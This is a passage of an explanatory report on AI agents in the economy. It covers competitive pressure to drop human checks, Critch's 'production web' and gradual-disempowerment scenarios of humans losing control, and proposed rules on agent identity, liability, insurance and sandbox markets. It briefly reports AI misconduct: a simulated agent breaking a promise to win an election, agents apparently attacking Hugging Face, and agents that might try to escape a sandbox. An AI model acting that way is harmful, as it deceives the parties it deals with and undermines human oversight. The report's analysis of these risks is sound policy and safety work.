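The proof works only if the largest errors in the record are vanishingly rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would go over the limit 5% of the time, and its line would shrink by about 4% each generation. Buyers who scrapped its offspring could then keep out every faulty type. So the claim that any imperfection is fatal is too strong, although nobody knows how errors would be distributed in a real market.

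A more important assumption is that people can't change the software. If a firm installed a clean copy on each new machine, the fault would not pass to the next generation. Farmers similarly decide which of their cattle breed. Quillette's *Why AI is not about to go feral* (2026) treats natural selection as a grave danger if AI systems start to reproduce without human supervision. AI companies already use AI to build AI, but people still decide which models to release.

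The model also leaves out collective action. In the model, owners of electricity sell all of it at any price, even zero. Real owners would surely ask why the shops were empty, and a government could cut off the power. The model shows which outcomes are stable but not how long an economy would take to reach them, so the 40 years in the table come only from numbers I invented.

To keep the economy serving people in this model, people would need to inspect the machines' software or control how it is copied. Spreading ownership more widely wouldn't help, since people already own everything. Limiting the number of machines wouldn't be enough either, because even with a limit of 1,000, a type that made two copies of itself and no consumer goods would gradually replace the others.

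### Slow checks and fast rivals

People might also give up control of their agents deliberately, because checking them takes time. Suppose two wholesalers, A and B, use agents to quote prices and accept orders. A person at each firm checks the large orders, which takes a day. A firm that drops the checks can answer in a minute and wins customers from its rival, but it also makes more mistakes. Each cell shows A's yearly profit, then B's, in millions of dollars.

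| | B keeps its checks | B drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its checks | $10, $10 | $5, $12 |
| A drops its checks | $12, $5 | $7, $7 |

As in the record collectors' dilemma, each firm earns $2 million more by dropping its checks, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore drop them and end up with $7 million instead of $10 million.

A fine of more than $2 million for dropping the checks would lead both firms to keep them, and both would be better off. If the regulator caught only one offender in four, the fine would have to exceed $8 million. A rule that covered only A would leave A with $5 million and B with $12 million, which is a problem if B is in another country.

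The case for a rule depends on what both firms earn without checks, shown in the bottom right cell. If mistakes cost the firms little and both earned $11 million without checks, the checks would be a waste, unless customers or neighbours paid for the mistakes. The public would then need a rule that the firms would oppose.

Businesses in the Magentic Marketplace simulation gained a great deal by replying first, which is some evidence for this pressure. But slower procedures helped the shop in Project Vend. As long as agents make expensive mistakes, a firm that drops its checks too early may lose to competitors that keep theirs.

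Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure to grow as agents improve. They add that governments tax and regulate human work much more heavily than AI work, which gives firms another reason to replace people. And if young people expect agents to take over purchasing or accounting, fewer will train for those jobs. After some years, the wholesalers might struggle to find anyone able to check a large order.

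### Firms that supply each other

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Critch, describes where such pressure might lead. In its main story, companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those without it fall behind. The most automated firms in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other, because they close deals faster. Together with robotic factories, they can eventually make everything they need. Critch calls this network a "production web".

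At first people get plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. Regulators lose track of the firms, which have stopped using ordinary banks. By the time people want to stop the network, they depend on it too heavily to do so. The firms go on using up farmland and clean water, which people need and machines don't.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. Both versions end as the original does, because competitors fill any role that one company leaves open. If this is right, fixing or shutting down a single company wouldn't help much, and people would have to change the terms on which all companies compete.

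The weakest part of the story is that the firms try to maximise production. A company that served its shareholders would want profits, which the shareholders could spend on food and clean water. Critch explains that the firms' real objectives are opaque and come from training that rewarded productive business practices. The disaster therefore requires both competition and agents that have drifted at least somewhat from what their owners want. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Critch has since put the chance that a gradual loss of control to AI ends in human extinction at about 50%, on top of other risks from AI. That is a personal judgement, and few estimates in this field are higher.

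### Trade among six agents

A production web would need AI agents to trade for purposes of their own. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested whether agents start to trade without being told to. They ran 24 small simulated worlds, each with six agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models, for up to 25 days. Each agent began with 38 units of "energy", used 3 a day plus a little for every call to its model, and stopped for good when it ran out. It could earn 14, 22 or 34 units by solving a computer security puzzle, but there were only three puzzles a day. The agents could send messages, hold elections and give each other energy.

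In a separate world with no puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages but transferred no energy. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, which had puzzles, agents made 86 transfers, though two of those worlds had no transfers. Many transfers helped an agent that didn't have enough energy to meet its next daily charge, and some were loans.

In half of these 12 worlds, the agents elected a leader who decided who got the puzzles. Candidates could then trade access to work for votes. One candidate wrote to another agent, "Back me for leader. You get one of the 3 task slots". The candidate won, gave the puzzles to others, and later admitted breaking its promise. Inequality was greater in the worlds with elected leaders than in those where the software assigned the puzzles at random, but the longest stretches without work were shorter.

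The researchers also ran four worlds in which running out of energy had no consequences. The agents made one transfer, compared with 41 in matching worlds, but they still promised each other access to puzzles and competed for office. When the researchers removed the instruction to survive but kept the consequences, the agents helped each other about as much as before. This suggests that the rules of a world affect agents' trade more than the wording of their instructions does.

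It is hard to conclude much more than that. The researchers supplied the scarcity, the elections and the means of transfer, and the models had learned about loans and broken campaign promises from human writing. There was only one world without puzzles. The agents weren't very good at staying alive either: in the main experiment they lasted an average of 11 days. And nobody in these worlds was a customer. The researchers decided which work earned energy, so the experiment can't show whether agents would stop producing what people want. (The next section covers proposals to keep agents' trade in separate "sandbox" economies.)

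### Who would own the machines

The most direct reply to these worries is that people would still own the machines. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of notes on the Alignment Forum, points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital. People would then remain the final buyers, and loyal agents could invest their money for them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition from copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that.

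The notes concede that only a small fraction of people own much capital. Suppose a village of ten people has a total yearly income of $1,000. Wages make up $600, which the ten share equally. The other $400 comes from capital. One villager owns 80% of the capital, and the other nine own equal shares of the rest.

| | Each of the nine | The main owner |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $69 | $380 |
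| No wages, total income twice as large | $44 | $1,600 |
| The same, with a 25% tax shared equally | $83 | $1,250 |

The village is twice as rich, but nine of its ten people are poorer. Without the tax, total income would have to rise 3.1-fold for them to be as well off as before. If all ten had owned equal shares, each would have $200. The reply therefore shows that some people would remain buyers and that the economy would make what they wanted. Whether it served the other nine would depend on the tax or on who owned the shares at the start. Automation might also concentrate ownership further, as in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model.

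Owners can lose their position too. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge (2025) that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite starting in a strong position. In Ely and Szentes's model, owning everything is worthless because the machines don't make what their owners want. Ownership protects people only if the agents are loyal.

### When a state no longer needs its taxpayers

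In the village, a 25% tax solves the problem. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such a tax would last. Governments have needed people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gave them a reason to provide schools and extend the vote. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might do the same.

A government also needs people to carry out its orders. Soldiers or officials sometimes refuse, but AI agents might not. They could help a government predict protests and stop them early. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AI systems to tell them what the law was and how to change it.

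The tax would therefore give the nine villagers an income, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. They could still vote, and in a country with strong courts and regular elections that might be enough. Norway is rich in oil and is a democracy, but it became one long before it found oil. The comparison with oil states therefore gives more reason to worry about countries that automate before their citizens have secure rights than to predict the same outcome everywhere.

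### Warnings, agreements and resistance

Loyal AI agents might help people prevent all this. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that presidents and heads of AI companies could ask truthful agents whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reason to act on the answer. Only a few governments and companies would have to agree, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which makes promises easier to keep. The notes guess that everyone losing power despite loyal AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disloyal AI.

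This reply works best if ownership is concentrated, because a few dozen people can reach an agreement more easily than millions can. But those few would have little reason to protect anyone else. If ownership were widely spread, the people with the most to lose would get the warning, but each could do little about it alone. A warning may not be enough in either case. The two wholesalers already know that they would both earn more if they kept their checks, but they have no way to hold each other to keeping them.

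People may also prefer not to hear the warning. The strongest opposing argument in the notes is that customers choose agents that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies supply those agents.

Laws could determine ownership directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest barring AI systems from owning some assets, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue at progressive rates. They expect such rules to be stopgaps, because the more a rule reduces income, the more firms gain by evading it, and a country that acts alone may fall behind its rivals. A government could instead give every citizen shares in AI companies. That would reduce output less than a ban, but existing owners would oppose it, and their influence over the law would grow the longer everyone else waited.

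Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* describe societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, as each change reinforces the next. Jedlička expects people to organise, and perhaps to start serious conflicts, before very capable AI arrives, because people act on what they expect to happen, as depositors do in a bank run.

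Early resistance could include strikes, which still work while employers need people. But it could also lead to bad rules, or to none if the two sides blocked each other. People would be more likely to act in time if they could see the change coming. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of workers and other capital, and tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision. In the machine economy, total output rose every year, and only a separate count of consumer goods would have revealed the problem.

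## Identity, liability and other proposed rules for AI agents

A government can't track how much AI agents spend unless it knows which buyers are agents and who owns them. Governments, shops and courts often can't tell at present. Several proposals would therefore tie each agent to a person or company before it can trade. Others would settle who pays when an agent causes harm, or move agents' dealings into markets designed for them.

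### Registering agents to an owner

AI agents have no system of legal identity comparable to those for people and companies. Hadfield and Koh mention that the Qin dynasty imposed surnames as early as the fourth century BC, partly to tax people, and that companies today have to register before they can sue. One option for AI would be to bar an agent from making contracts unless a person or company has registered as accountable for it.

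*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work and compares it to number plates on cars, which don't show the driver's name but let the police look it up.

Suppose an agent orders a $480 television from a small online shop. It presents an ID with a number unique to that running copy of the agent. The ID also holds certificates, such as one stating that a person reviews the agent's purchases. A trusted intermediary keeps the owner's name and tells the shop only that a real person is behind the order. If the payment is fraudulent, a court can make the intermediary disclose the name. If the agent gives part of the job to helper agents, their IDs can be traced back to that agent.

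The main drawback of linking an agent to a person is the loss of privacy. A leak could reveal what a person's agent has been doing and show criminals whose agent is worth attacking. Whistleblowers and others who need anonymity could lose it, so Chan and colleagues don't recommend such links for every use of an agent.

Certificates can also mislead. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. Chan and colleagues cite research that found sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. This is presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from being certified.

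Registration does little about an agent that breaks into a system, because attackers don't identify themselves. According to its incident report, OpenAI didn't find until July 20, 2026 that its own agents had probably carried out the July 11–13 attack on Hugging Face. Registration helps mainly where the other side can refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

Parts of such a system exist. Walmart's agent profiles tie an agent to a customer's account, and signed payment mandates tie a purchase to the signer. But Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that today's technical standards can show that an agent has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. They propose an independent registry that links every agent to a legal person, and software that checks each agent's actions against the rules that apply to it. They are promoting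 their own design, and they list testing it among the open questions.

A registry would also be hard to start. Shops won't require registration while most agents are unregistered, and owners have little reason to register their agents until shops require it. A large platform or a law could break the deadlock by making registration mandatory.

### Records that keep sellers honest

Once agents have lasting identities, customers can share records of how the agents behave. Suppose a selling agent deals with a different customer each time. It earns $10 from an honest sale and $30 from sending a fake. Cheating earns more and loses no future sales, because the customer wouldn't have come back anyway. Now suppose every customer can see a shared record, and nobody buys from an agent that has cheated. The agent can earn $30 once, or $10 from each sale for as long as it stays in business. It earns more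 by being honest if it expects to make more than three sales.

Reputation works only if the agent can't edit its record. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) models a market in which players can erase the latest entry in their record, much as a restaurant might pay a customer to delete a bad review. Others see the entries that remain, but not how long the player has been trading. A player therefore never has to accept a worse record, and behaves well only when a better one is worth more than what it would gain by behaving badly. Once its record is as valuable as it can get, it has no reason to behave well again. If players stay in the market for a long time, most of them reach that point, and almost nobody cooperates.

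Hadfield and Koh mention an exception, in which players who stay for a medium length of time can sometimes keep cooperating. It doesn't seem to cover ordinary shopping, where customers want to buy more from a seller whose products are good. Pei finds that in this case, sellers who can erase bad marks never supply good products in any equilibrium that survives a little uncertainty about what the players want. The model is very simple, but Pei cites research that found only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although far more customers were dissatisfied.

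Honest sellers can suffer from this too. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), an earlier paper by Pei, finds that when sellers can easily erase their records, reputations take longer to build and the gains from building them disappear, even if only a small fraction of sellers would sell bad products and erase the evidence.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a marketplace could digitally sign a statement each time an agent completes a sale properly. The agent would show these statements to future customers, who could check the signatures. The agent couldn't forge the statements, but it could still hide sales that went badly. A marketplace could reveal such omissions by publishing the agent's total number of sales, since 40 signed statements mean much more after 50 sales than after 5,000.

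### Why a record should sometimes expire

Keeping records forever can also cause a market to break down. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021), in *Memory and Markets*, modelled sellers whose quality changes over time and found that this eventually happens if average quality is low.

Suppose, for example, that 100 sellers have clean records, and each year a tenth of those still clean have a bad spell and get a permanent mark. Nobody buys from a seller with a mark, so a seller that improves has no chance to prove it. If customers don't trust newcomers either, only about 12 sellers still have customers after 20 years. Deleting marks after a few years would give the others a second chance, at the risk of letting some bad sellers back in. American credit agencies have to delete most bad marks after seven years.

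An AI agent's track record can go out of date in a day if its owner replaces the model, because the new model might be better or worse than the old one. Customers would need to know which model each rating refers to, and a careful owner might delay a useful update to keep a good record.

Customers may also herd towards a few agents with long, favourable records. Hadfield and Koh cite Koh and Li's *Balanced Social Learning* (2026) on this danger. Suppose one agent has 1,000 good reviews and a newcomer has none. Every customer may sensibly choose the first, so nobody would find out if the newcomer were better. A marketplace could send the newcomer one customer in twenty, but those customers would be taking a risk for everyone else's benefit.

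### Licences for law, finance and infrastructure

Customer reviews come too late if an agent's first mistake does serious harm, and customers often can't judge legal or financial advice even afterwards. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may need licences like those held by lawyers and electricians. An agent would need special training and tests before it could work in law, finance or critical infrastructure, and might have to use approved platforms where others could monitor it.

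Something close to this exists in England. In 2025 the regulator of solicitors authorised Garfield AI, a law firm whose AI system helps businesses recover small debts. If a customer owes a plumber £2,000, the system can draft the demand and the court papers, but the plumber has to approve each step. The system is not allowed to propose case law. The authorisation covers the firm rather than the AI system, and named solicitors remain accountable. Since 2018, EU financial rules have also required firms that trade with algorithms to test them and to be able to cancel all their orders at once.

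Licensing takes time as well as money. If a test lasts six months and developers release a better model every four, licensed agents will always be out of date. Large companies can afford the tests more easily than small ones, so licences may protect them from competition. Hadfield and Koh mention that a regulator could let private companies do the testing, but it would then have to prevent a repeat of TRUSTe.

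### One bad purchase in court

Suppose a woman tells her AI agent to buy a new television for at most $500. The agent shows the shop a mandate that contains only the price limit. It buys a refurbished set for $480, and the shop doesn't take returns.

If a human assistant had done this, agency law would fairly clearly require the woman to pay the shop, and she could then claim her loss from the assistant. The assistant had no actual authority to buy a refurbished set. But the shop knew only about the $500 and could reasonably think the purchase was allowed, so the assistant had what lawyers call *apparent authority*. If the mandate had said "new only", the shop couldn't have held her to the purchase.

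An AI agent isn't a legal person, so someone harmed by one can't claim anything from it. American law generally treats a program as a tool and its actions as the user's own. The person harmed could seek compensation from the company that provides the agent, but the company's terms of service probably limit what it owes. Hadfield and Koh add that an agent's authority is hard to define when its instructions are very general. If someone tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million, almost any purchase might be part of the plan.

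A model act from 1999, adopted by nearly every American state, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviews it. In 2024 the United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting for countries to copy. The Model Law normally attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out.

The model law, which has no legal force until a country enacts it, also covers actions the user didn't expect. The other side can't rely on such an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The woman would probably still lose, because the shop had no indication that she wanted a new set. But if the shop's page had contained hidden text instructing agents to buy refurbished sets, the shop could hardly claim ignorance.

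Courts have already had to decide whose knowledge counts when a program makes a trade. In 2017, programs on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange made trades at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that the contracts stood. It considered what the programmer had known when writing the program, because the program did only what its code prescribed. That test would be hard to apply to a language model, because nobody specifies in advance how it will respond to an offer.

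Companies can't easily blame their agents either. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which Blycha and colleagues cite, a customer relied on a chatbot's wrong answer about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024.

The EU's new product liability directive wouldn't let the woman claim the lower value of a refurbished television from the agent's developer. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects, whether or not they were careless, but it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data. A court also has to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, as Blycha and colleagues note. The directive might apply if the agent had also bought a wall bracket that was too weak, and the set had fallen on her son. For most bad purchases,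 a good returns policy would help her more than any of these laws.

### Should the owner or the developer pay?

Hadfield and Koh point out that few laws make people pay for harm that they could neither foresee nor prevent, but Blycha and colleagues don't accept unpredictability as an excuse. In the common-law cases they cite, a defendant can be liable if the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if exactly how it happened was not. They argue that after so many published incidents, anyone who deploys an agent ought to know that it may exceed its instructions. That seems right for an owner who gives an agent a bank account and no spending limit. It is harsher on someone who sets a sensible limit but whose agent causes harm through a flaw that only the developer could have found.

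Liability also affects how careful people are. Suppose an agent does $100 of harm a year to strangers. Its owner can prevent $30 of this by spending $10 on checks, and the developer can prevent $50 by spending $20 on tests.

| Who pays for the harm | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | $10 | $70 | $80 |
| The developer | $20 | $50 | $70 |
| The developer, unless the owner was careless | $30 | $20 | $50 |

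An owner who has to pay for the harm her agent causes will run what checks she can, but she can't run the developer's tests. She might pay extra for a safer agent, which would give the developer a reason to test it, but only if she could tell that it was safer. She may not be able to, given that the people with the weaker model in Project Deal didn't notice that they were getting worse prices. If only the developer has to pay, the owner has no reason to check anything.

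The last rule gives both of them a reason to take care, but a court must determine whether the owner was careless. That requires good logs, and a lawsuit can cost more than a television. Developer liability is also awkward for models that anyone can download and modify, since the developer can't control what users do to them. A developer that expects large claims may raise its prices or withdraw a useful agent.

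A lawsuit in California may show how far a developer's responsibility extends. Blycha and colleagues report that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested very capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. A court has yet to rule on these allegations.

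### Compulsory insurance

Liability doesn't deter someone who can't pay. Suppose an owner has $20,000, and each year her agent has a one in 1,000 chance of doing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $1,000 a year, but she can lose only $20,000, so her own expected loss is $20. A $200 safeguard that halves the risk would prevent $500 of expected damage, but she won't buy it because it would save her only $10.

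If the law made her insure the full $1 million, a fair premium would be about $1,000 without the safeguard and $500 with it. She would now buy the safeguard, and any victims would get their money. Most countries already require drivers to have insurance for similar reasons.

The insurer has to know how risky each agent is, though. Chan and colleagues suggest that systems for supervising agents could supply some of the data, such as how often people reject what an agent proposes. But a new model has no claims history, and its predecessor's may be a poor guide to its risk.

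Shared errors are a more serious obstacle. An insurer with 10,000 customers like this one expects ten claims a year, and can plan for them. If a faulty update made all 10,000 agents fail together, the claims would come to $10 billion. The insurer could limit how many customers use the same model, or buy insurance of its own, but a government might still have to cover the largest losses. Some insurers are instead moving to exclude AI from their cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies.

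Blycha and colleagues worry that strict liability without workable insurance would discourage firms from using agents at all. That may be the right result for agents that could do great damage. Compulsory insurance for an agent that orders groceries would probably cost more to administer than it would save.

### Agents that own property

An agent could also pay for its mistakes itself if the law let it own property and it had assets that a court could seize. Hadfield and Koh compare this to the corporation, which isn't human but can own property and appear in court.

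*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) works out such a proposal in detail, starting from an imagined case in 2030. A man lets his AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, which consult several other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one decided to use that connection.

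Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean that the law can trace an agent's action to a person, which registration provides. "Thick" identity means telling the agents themselves apart, so that a penalty falls on the agent that made the decision. They think the law needs both, because people won't know about many of the things their agents do.

One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. Suppose an A-corp sells televisions. Its owners give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which can give its subordinates limited permissions, such as buying up to $5,000 of inventory. A contract is valid only if it carries the certificate. If a television catches fire, the customer sues the A-corp, and a court can take its money or computing power. The owners might also have to pay if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

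According to Arbel and colleagues, the manager would then be careful even if it didn't care about the law, because it would need money and computing power to pursue its goals. It would share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money, and the survivors would behave like single, coherent decision-makers that respond to fines.

Today's agents give this argument limited support. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper in Project Vend, sold goods below cost and kept giving discounts, so the threat of losing money doesn't yet seem to make an agent careful. Bankruptcy would eventually remove such A-corps, but their customers and suppliers would bear some of the losses. An owner could also put $1,000 into an A-corp and have it risk causing $1 million of damage. Preventing this would require a minimum amount of capital or compulsory insurance.

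A-corps would also conflict with Kulveit and colleagues' proposal to bar AI systems from owning some assets. They could help AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy. Human ownership reduces this danger only while the owners can still control what the company does.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers agents that have no owner, or whose owner nobody can find. It compares them to ships, which a court can seize and try because their owners are often far away. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because an agent, unlike a ship, can copy itself to another location. A court would have to find the agent's money or computers and be able to freeze them.

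*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that letting an AI system hold assets in its own name could improve safety, because people would have a more stable way to reward it for good behaviour. This depends on whether the system wants assets, which is hard to establish.

The European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic persons" in 2017, but the EU didn't adopt it. Utah has forbidden its authorities to grant legal personhood to AI. Ordinary companies already come fairly close to A-corps in practice, as the AI-run Andon Market did, but people own them and sit on their boards.

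### What happens when an agent copies itself

An agent that owes money could copy itself and leave the debt behind, unless the law specifies which debts the copy inherits. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, argue that such rules could take more forms than people are used to, because existing institutions developed for people, who can't be copied.

One study simulated a market in which 16 providers planned routes for eight customers. It made an exact copy of each provider's planning skill and treated the copies in three ways.

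| The copy is | Who owns the copied skill | Who has to do the job | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new supplier | The copy | The copy | The copy |
| Licensed capacity | The original provider | A temporary program with no account | The original provider |
| A successor | The copy | The original and the copy share the duty | Whichever does the job |

The computers did the same work in all three versions and completed all 64 jobs. The first and third versions had 40 economic participants, and the second had 24. A successor inherited the original's standing commitment but not its money.

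The simulation doesn't show which arrangement works best. Every job succeeded, so it didn't test who pays when a shared duty fails, which is the case a creditor would care about. If a failed agent's copies all share its debts, a customer can claim from any of them, but an owner may avoid making useful copies. Without this shared liability, copying becomes an easy way to escape a debt.

### Markets built for agents

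All these rules would apply to agents in the ordinary economy. Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, consider giving agents markets of their own, which they call "sandbox economies". They classify these markets by whether people plan them or they emerge on their own, and by whether they are sealed off from the human economy or open to it. Examples from earlier sections fit three of the four combinations.

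| | Sealed off | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Magentic Marketplace, where no real money or goods changed hands | Project Deal, where people exchanged real goods |
| Emerging by itself | No example yet | AI agents shopping on retailers' websites |

Tomašev and colleagues expect the bottom right case by default, in which agents take part in the existing economy. They worry that a crash among agents could then spread to everyone else. A separate currency might help contain it. Suppose agents trade computing time for credits, and people supervise the exchange of credits for dollars. If the price of computing time collapses overnight, the supervisors can pause the exchange before the agents start selling shares to cover their losses.

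A completely sealed market would be useless because nobody outside could benefit from it, but each opening makes it less safe as well as more useful. Nobody controls how open the market is, because one company can connect its agents to the outside even if every other company would rather keep the agents separate.

### Equal budgets and public goals

A planned market could also give everyone the same budget to bid for resources, an idea Tomašev and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin considered the result fair if nobody would rather have what someone else ended up with, a condition he called the *envy test*.

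Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits, and their agents bid for ten daytime hours and ten night hours on a powerful computer. Ana values a daytime hour at $2 and a night hour at $1, and Ben values them the other way round. If they split the hours evenly, each gets $15 of value. If the auction settles at ten credits an hour, Ana buys all the daytime hours and Ben buys all the night hours. Each then gets $20 of value, and neither would prefer the other's hours.

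Equal budgets don't make the agents equally skilled, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. A weak agent can still bid too much or for the wrong thing. The budgets stay equal only if people can't buy more credits with dollars, which requires a fairly closed market. The organisers also have to stop one person from posing as 100 people to collect 100 budgets. They could ask for proof, such as an iris scan, that each account belongs to a different person, but many people would object. People without an agent would get nothing unless somebody bid for them.

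Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", which reward agents for serving a public goal. Suppose a city wants less traffic at rush hour and pays one credit for each car journey an agent postpones. An agent whose owner can leave at ten instead of eight earns a credit and spends it on something she wants. But an agent could claim credits for journeys that nobody had planned, and the scheme would favour people who choose their own working hours. Tomašev and colleagues cite critics of earlier mission policies, who warn about such side effects and about officials who impose goals from above or favour particular companies.

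### Thirty years of computational markets

In 1988, before the web existed, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed a market where programs would buy and sell computing resources. A program would pay rent for the memory it used, for example, and the computer could delete data that nobody would pay to keep.

Michael Wellman built a working version in 1993 and applied it to transport. Simulated shippers moved goods across a network whose routes became more expensive as they filled. When shippers paid only the average cost of a route, they overused crowded routes because each ignored the delay it caused the others. Wellman then added carriers that charged for the extra cost of each load, and the shippers' separate choices produced the best overall plan.

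Much of *Virtual Agent Economies* deals with identity, reputation and supervision because the agents in a modern sandbox would belong to strangers, and some would try to cheat. Wellman could mostly leave these subjects out because one designer controlled all of his programs and knew what each was trying to achieve.

In December 2025 some of the same researchers extended the argument in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They suggest that very general abilities may first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in one powerful system. One agent might find security flaws, another write programs and a third have access to a bank. Testing each agent alone could miss what they can do together. The researchers therefore propose that such agents deal with each other in sandbox markets with audits, reputations and oversight. Like joint tests of trading programs, this addresses the weakness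 of testing agents separately, but nobody has shown that it would work with agents trying to escape the sandbox.

### Official rules and guidance in 2026

By December 2026, governments had written much more guidance about AI agents than binding law. Most of the binding rules cover AI or products in general.

| Measure | Status | Effect on agents |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Binding since January 2026 | A company that made or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously |
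| EU AI Act, transparency rules | Binding since August 2026 | People have to be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system |
| EU product liability directive | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Developers can be liable for defective software |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority's advice on AI agents | Guidance on existing law | Businesses answer for their agents as they do for their staff |
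| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Companies should limit what agents can do and keep people accountable |
| US standards institute NIST's agent initiative | Voluntary standards, in development | Agents should be secure and able to work with each other's systems |

The British guidance creates no new duties, but the consumer law behind it is binding. Since April 2025, the authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking that law. If a shop's AI agent invents a discount deadline to hurry a customer, the shop is responsible even if another company supplied the agent.

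*Governance by Design* (2026), a proposal for organising societies of AI agents, cites both the Singaporean framework and the NIST initiative. Companies don't have to follow either, but voluntary standards can become hard to avoid if large customers insist on them or if a court treats them as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Governments would also need a common standard for agent IDs before they could sensibly require them.

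None of these measures requires owners to register their agents. From December 2027 the EU will require companies to enter many high-risk AI systems in a database, but each entry will describe a product rather than the individual agents that run on it.
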